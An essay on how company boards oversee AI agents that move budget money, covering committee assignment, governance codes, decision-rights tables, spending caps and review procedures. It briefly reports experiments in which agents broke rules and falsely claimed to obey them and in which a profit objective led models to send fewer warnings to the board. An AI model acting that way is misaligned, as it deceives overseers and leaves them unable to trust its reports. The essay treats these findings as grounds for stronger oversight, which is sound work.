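Large American companies differ in which part of the board oversees AI. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that 54% of S&P 100 companies disclosed board oversight of AI in their 2025 proxy statements, the documents sent to shareholders before annual votes. Of those companies, 63% assigned it to a committee and 37% to the full board. The 46% that did not disclose board oversight may still have it. Henderson and Smith found that most S&P 500 boards have added technology to an existing committee's work, usually the audit committee's. Only 17% have a separate technology committee, up from 10% in 2018.

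The audit committee has the advantage of independence from management when overseeing an agent that moves money. The Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025) recommends that every member of the audit committee be an independent non-executive. The committee oversees the finance chief and meets the internal and outside auditors at least once a year without managers present. The risk committee, by contrast, should include executives and needs only one independent member. Under King V, the board may assign oversight of technology to the risk committee, so a finance chief could sit on the committee that reviews her own agent.

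An audit committee knows controls better than it knows markets, though, and it already has a full agenda. The full board should oversee an agent that advises on acquisitions or new markets, because it has to weigh that advice against everything else the company is doing. Under King V, the full board also remains accountable for work it gives to a committee, and the directors still have to consider what the committee tells them.

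Directors' knowledge of AI is hard to measure. Henderson and Smith, who work at the accounting firm EY, found that 37% of S&P 500 companies cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022. Companies cited such experience for only 5% of all directors. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) cites another report, in which only 13% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI-related expertise. The two counts probably define expertise differently, and companies have a reason to describe their own directors generously. Axios also cites a McKinsey survey in which 66% of directors said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI.

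Companies whose boards understand new technology tend to be more profitable. In *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, Weill, Woerner and Banner classed 26% of large companies' boards as savvy about AI and other new technology in 2024. Those companies' return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) was 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average. This doesn't show that the directors caused the higher profits, because successful companies can attract sought-after directors more easily and have more money to spend on technology.

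A single expert can also make a board less careful if the other directors stop asking questions. Most of the questions they need to ask require no technical training: how often the agent's forecasts have been right, how much money it can move before a person reviews the decision, and who can switch it off. *Can AI Do Strategy?* proposes "agent scorecards" that would show a board an agent's risk appetite and biases before the board gives it authority. A useful scorecard would include tests based on the company's own files, such as one that checks whether the agent's advice changes when it reports to someone with a bonus at stake.

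Boards also have to ask about AI often enough. In a late-2025 survey of 772 directors and executives, 26% of directors said they discussed AI at every board meeting, according to Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*. Protiviti, a consultancy, would like the figure to be higher. A company whose AI only summarises documents hardly needs to discuss it at every meeting, but one whose agent can change the budget every day should at least give the board the totals of those changes each time.

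### What codes and standards require

Most codes are clearer about who is accountable than about what that person should do. South Africa's King V code applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *King V data information and technology what you need to know*. South African law doesn't expressly require boards to oversee AI, as Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) explains, but King V recommends clear accountability for AI's decisions and outcomes, with human oversight and override in proportion to the risk. It also recommends that the board approve a framework of delegated authority and consider having someone periodically check that the company's technology is effective. A company can do much of this by adding the agent to its existing table of authority limits.

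ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, an organisation must have an AI policy and define roles, responsibilities and authorities, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* adds that risk and audit staff can use the standard for internal audits and management reviews. The certificate is evidence of an orderly process, but it doesn't show that the agent's transfers make money. Under ISO/IEC 38507, a related standard for boards, the board remains accountable for how the organisation uses AI (ISO (2022) publishes both).

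Singapore's framework has the most practical detail. Its first version came out in January 2026. It is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents, as Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* points out. IMDA prefers limits that an agent can't get around. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the company should block the tool rather than just forbid it in the prompt. Lee and colleagues' office experiment supports this advice, because agents often broke rules they had read in internal documents.

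IMDA also advises that people generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under this rule, a unit manager who can approve up to $100,000 couldn't get around that limit by asking an agent to spend $250,000.

The framework includes more than a dozen case studies, but companies supplied them, and several of those companies sell the systems described. The case studies are therefore better evidence of what a company can build than of what improves decisions. The framework also outlines responsibilities for leaders, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users, but omits internal audit, which a company with a budget agent would need to add.

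### Which decisions can an agent take?

A company can sort its decisions by asking how much money is at stake, whether it can undo the decision, how the decision affects people, and how soon the results will show whether it worked. One bad answer should be enough to require a person's approval. If the company averaged the answers instead, an agent could cancel a $30,000 safety inspection without approval because the sum is small and the saving shows up immediately.

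Whether a decision can be reversed depends partly on what happens after it. IMDA warns that an action becomes hard to reverse once it creates obligations to others, such as a contract or a sale. A company can move money back to a research budget in a minute, but a researcher who left when her project lost its funding may not return. A transfer that looks reversible in the ledger can still need a person's approval because of its effect on people.

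The longer results take to arrive, the further an agent's mistake can spread. If an agent moves $5 million a week and the first results take six weeks, it will have moved $30 million before anyone can tell whether its method works. The company can slow the agent down, find an earlier indicator of success, or require approval until the first results come in.

Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, similarly considered how bad an error in handling an IT support request would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

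Far fewer budget decisions would belong in the first group. An employee whose password reset fails will complain within minutes, but a unit that loses its advertising budget may not notice that it has fewer customers until the following year.

### Who proposes, approves, carries out and checks

The table applies the four questions to a company with a budget agent and divides each decision into the steps that Fama and Jensen distinguished.

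| Decision | Proposes | Approves | Carries out | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget transfer within all the agent's limits | Agent | Finance chief, in advance, by setting limits the board has agreed | Agent | Risk staff, from weekly samples |
| Transfer above any limit | Agent or unit head | Finance chief, or the board if the change is material | Finance staff | Internal audit |
| Annual budget | Unit heads, with the agent comparing their requests | Board | Chief executive and finance chief | Audit committee |
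| Plant closure or redundancies | Chief executive, with the agent's forecast attached | Board | Managers | Internal audit, with employment lawyers |
| Acquisition | Chief executive | Board | Chief executive | Non-executive directors, after one year and three |
| Change to the agent's model, objective or limits | Finance chief | Audit committee | Technical staff | Internal audit |
| Suspending the agent | Anybody | Finance chief or head of risk, each acting alone | Technical staff | Audit committee, before a restart |

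The agent both proposes and carries out a decision only in the first row, so its limits there need particular care. The finance chief approves a type of transfer in advance, much as a manager gives an employee a company card. The agent doesn't have final approval in any row. It may block a payment that looks fraudulent, but a person has to be able to release it.

Companies could easily overlook changes to the agent itself when dividing decision rights. A supplier's update can alter how the agent divides a budget even though its limits stay the same. IMDA recommends a review after model updates and changes to an agent's tools, with lighter checks for small changes to the wording of a prompt. A change of objective deserves the full review, because a single phrase about profit made some models send fewer warnings to the board in So's experiment.

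A small company without internal auditors or risk staff could pay an outside accountant or ask a non-executive director to test a sample of transfers, as long as the person who runs the agent isn't the only one who checks it.

### A limit that allows $65 million

Suppose an agent may move up to $250,000 at a time within a $200 million annual budget. Each transfer is at most 0.125% of the budget, but at 20 transfers a week, the agent could move $5 million a week and $65 million in a 13-week quarter, nearly a third of the year's budget, without breaking its limit. In a year it could move $260 million, more than the whole budget, because the same money can move more than once. A board that meets six times a year would learn of roughly $43 million in transfers at each meeting.

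The company therefore also needs a cap on the total, which it can work out from the loss it could accept before somebody steps in. If a run of bad transfers might waste 20% of the money moved, and the company could accept losing $1 million, the cap should be $5 million. Without a cap, the same mistakes could cost $13 million in a quarter.

The details of the cap matter:

- If it resets every quarter, the agent can move $5 million on 31 March and another $5 million on 1 April. A rolling total for the past 13 weeks closes this gap.
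- If it counts only the net change, the agent can move money from one unit to another and back for ever. Each move might interrupt a campaign or delay an order, so the cap should count every transfer.
- A unit with a $4 million budget could lose all of it before the agent reached the cap. Each unit needs its own limit, such as 10% of its budget.
- Five agents with separate caps could move $25 million between them. They need a shared cap, and the company needs a central list of its agents, which IMDA also recommends.

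Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's case studies, puts a similar ceiling on the agent that runs its payroll. Each month the human resources director limits the agent's total payments to base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. This suits payroll because the company knows roughly what the total should be before the month starts. A company has no such figure for budget transfers, so it has to base the ceiling on how much it can afford to lose.

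The cap will sometimes stop good transfers too. An agent working at full speed would use up the $5 million in a week, and if demand really had shifted, the finance chief would have to approve every other transfer that quarter herself. A company could raise the cap once the agent has a good record, but it should do so through the audit committee, because a finance chief who is tired of approving transfers has a reason to want a higher cap.

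### Does a better AI need less authority?

In Gans's mathematical model of AI as a company's strategist, the AI needs the least formal authority where its analysis is strongest. This is contrary to the intuition that an agent should get more authority as it gets better.

In the model, a company makes three connected decisions. Each has a right answer, and the company also gains when its decisions fit together, as when a luxury brand has a factory suited to small batches. A strategist, who can be a person or an AI, forms a view on one of the decisions. If the strategist has formal control, the company does what the strategist thinks best. Otherwise the strategist only advises, and the manager in charge follows the advice with probability ρ and uses her own judgment the rest of the time.

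The main result is easiest to understand without the gains from fit. Let the right answer be worth V, and let the strategist be right with probability s and the manager with probability m. If the manager follows the strategist's advice with probability ρ, advice is worth (ρs + (1 − ρ)m)V, while control is worth sV. Formal control therefore adds (1 − ρ)(s − m)V. If the manager always follows the advice (ρ = 1), control adds nothing, because the company makes the same choice either way.

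Gans compares two decisions. In a supply chain decision with plenty of data, the AI is right 90% of the time and the manager 80%, and she follows its advice 85% of the time. If the right answer is worth $1 million, giving the AI formal control adds 0.15 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $15,000. In a decision about entering a new market, the AI is right 70% of the time and the manager 60%, but she follows its advice only 40% of the time, so giving it control adds $60,000. Control adds less in the supply chain decision, even though the AI is more accurate there, because the manager already follows most of its advice.

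Gans therefore suggests three arrangements. Where a decision depends mostly on judgment, people should lead, with AI as an adviser. Where there is a moderate amount of data, it may be right to give the AI formal control under human oversight, because it is useful but not yet persuasive. Where data is plentiful, people should keep formal control so that somebody is accountable, and the AI can still influence their decisions.

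The mathematics has a flaw, though it doesn't overturn the main result. The paper's final formula values advice that the manager follows at her accuracy rather than the strategist's, which contradicts an earlier equation. As a result, control can still add value when the manager always obeys, even though nothing about the choice has changed. (One of the worked examples also prints 0.16 where the sum gives 0.32.)

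A bigger problem is that Gans, who calls the paper a thought experiment, assumes that AI does best when data is plentiful and people do best when judgment is needed. He admits that this relies on stereotypes. In the Kickstarter tournament, the best models ranked new products better than experts did from short descriptions alone.

The model also links trust to accuracy, but a manager can trust an inaccurate AI. Suppose a manager would be right 80% of the time by herself, and the AI is right only 60% of the time but is so persuasive that she follows it in 85% of cases. She will then be right 63% of the time, so the company loses 17 percentage points of accuracy even though it has given the AI no authority.

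Managers in the model follow advice at the same rate whether it is right or wrong. Suppose instead that the supply chain manager accepts 90% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. She still follows its advice 85% of the time. If she is right in 80% of the cases she decides herself, the company gets 93% of its decisions right, compared with 90% if the AI had control. Giving the AI formal control now loses the company $30,000 instead of gaining it $15,000. The value of formal control therefore depends on whether the manager can tell good advice from bad.

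The strategist in the model also wants the company to earn as much as possible. An agent with a poor objective, or one that favours its supervisor, can do more harm the more readily people follow its recommendations. Withholding formal authority isn't enough to protect a company from such an agent, so overseers have to check samples of its recommendations as well as its transfers.

Gans also suggests giving an AI formal control early on, to overcome people's distrust, and taking that control away as trust grows, which is the reverse of a trial period. This approach makes sense if the company already knows the AI is right, but managers' distrust may be the company's best evidence that the AI is wrong.

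### Procedures for reviewing an agent's work

Reading all 1,040 transfers a year at ten minutes each would take about 173 hours and cost only $26,000 at $150 an hour. A thorough two-hour review of each would take 2,080 hours, more than one person's working year. Most of the measures below therefore suit large decisions and a random sample of small ones. The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect, because it comes from experiments that tested something else.

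Before seeing the agent's recommendation, the person approving a decision can write down what she would do and why. In the experiment by Kanis and colleagues, managers under time pressure remembered fewer of their own points when they had AI, so a written first view might help them defend the decision later, though the experiment didn't test this. *Beyond Black Boxes* found that GPT-4o improved plans managers had already drafted, so the AI can still help after a manager has written her own view. After a year, the company can also compare how often the manager's first view, the agent's recommendation and the final decision were right, to find out whether her involvement adds anything.

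A company can also require at least one serious alternative to the option the agent recommends. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises a debate in which the sociologist James Evans argues that AI should amplify the disagreements that strategic judgment depends on instead of giving a single recommendation. The trendslop study found that models from different developers recommended much the same strategies, which is a practical reason to get the alternative from a person. The head of the unit that would lose money has the strongest motive to find a good one, but also has a motive to exaggerate, so finance should check the numbers.

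Independent reruns show how much a forecast depends on its assumptions, and in Cummins's simulations it depended on them heavily. But rerunning the same model won't expose a mistake it makes every time. Suppose half of the first agent's errors come from a weakness that the checking agent shares. If the checker misses all of those and 10% of the rest, it will miss 55% of the first agent's errors overall. Another supplier's model may have the same weakness, so a simple spreadsheet or fixed rule can be a better comparison.

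Cyber Sierra, another company in IMDA's collection, has a second model judge its agent's answers to security questionnaires and stops the agent after three failed attempts. The case study reports that the work now takes 15 minutes instead of more than 100 hours, but gives no error rate.

Decision logs should record the agent's version, its instructions, the options it dropped and what the person decided. Lee and colleagues found that agents sometimes falsely report that they obeyed a rule, so the system that moves the money should write the log, rather than the agent. IMDA recommends preventing anyone from deleting records of failures, and warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. Storing logs costs little, but they can be expensive in a lawsuit because the other side may read them.

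Scored forecasts work best for frequent decisions. A budget agent that makes 1,040 transfers a year will soon have enough forecasts to judge its accuracy, but a board might need decades to make enough acquisitions for the same test. The merger forecasting system shows that past results can improve an AI's predictions. To learn what would have happened without a transfer, the company could hold back one in 20 at random, or 52 a year, and compare the results, though it would lose the gains from any good transfers it held back.

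A successful trial period is weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than it seems. If an agent makes 260 transfers in its first quarter without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1.1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 12 a year. The calculation also assumes that the transfers are independent and that next year resembles this one, but in Back Bay Battery the hard part started around the fourth year. Trials are still worthwhile for finding common faults before they do much harm, preferably with the agent only proposing transfers at first, but they can't rule out rare faults.

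Someone must be able to suspend the agent without asking the person who benefits from it. The agent also needs automatic limits, because software as fast as Knight Capital's can do great damage before a person notices. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when the approver can't be reached. Suspending the agent can also cause problems, such as leaving a supplier unpaid or a campaign half funded, so the company should test a suspension on a quiet day to find out what breaks.

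Finally, staff need practice in deciding without the agent. IMDA warns that people can lose basic skills when agents take over the junior work that used to train them, and may then be unable to run a critical process when the agent fails. A finance team could handle one unit's transfers by hand for a month each year. If the agent is good, the team's decisions that month will probably be worse, but the practice maintains their skills. It also gives the company another comparison between people and the agent.

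### When controls become paperwork

All these measures can turn into empty routines. A manager can write "probably agree" as her first view, a unit head can submit an absurd rival option, and a committee can approve a log nobody has opened. Adding reviewers may make each one less careful, because each assumes another has read the proposal.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. These figures are easy to collect, but they don't measure whether a reviewer stopped the right proposals. Reviewers who know they are being tracked can also manipulate the figures by rejecting a few proposals at random and waiting a few minutes before each decision.

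The company could test reviewers by adding 20 deliberately bad proposals to the queue each year, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many each reviewer stops. A reviewer who catches 30% of bad proposals would stop about six, and one who catches 10% would stop about two. With only 20 proposals, some of the difference could be luck, but the count is still more informative than an override rate. Realistic mistakes take work to invent, and the company should tell reviewers that it plants them, because they may otherwise feel tricked.

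The same test can help a company decide which controls to drop. A control that hasn't changed a decision in a year may be useless, or there may have been nothing for it to catch. Before dropping the control, the company can plant the kind of mistake it is meant to catch and see whether it does.
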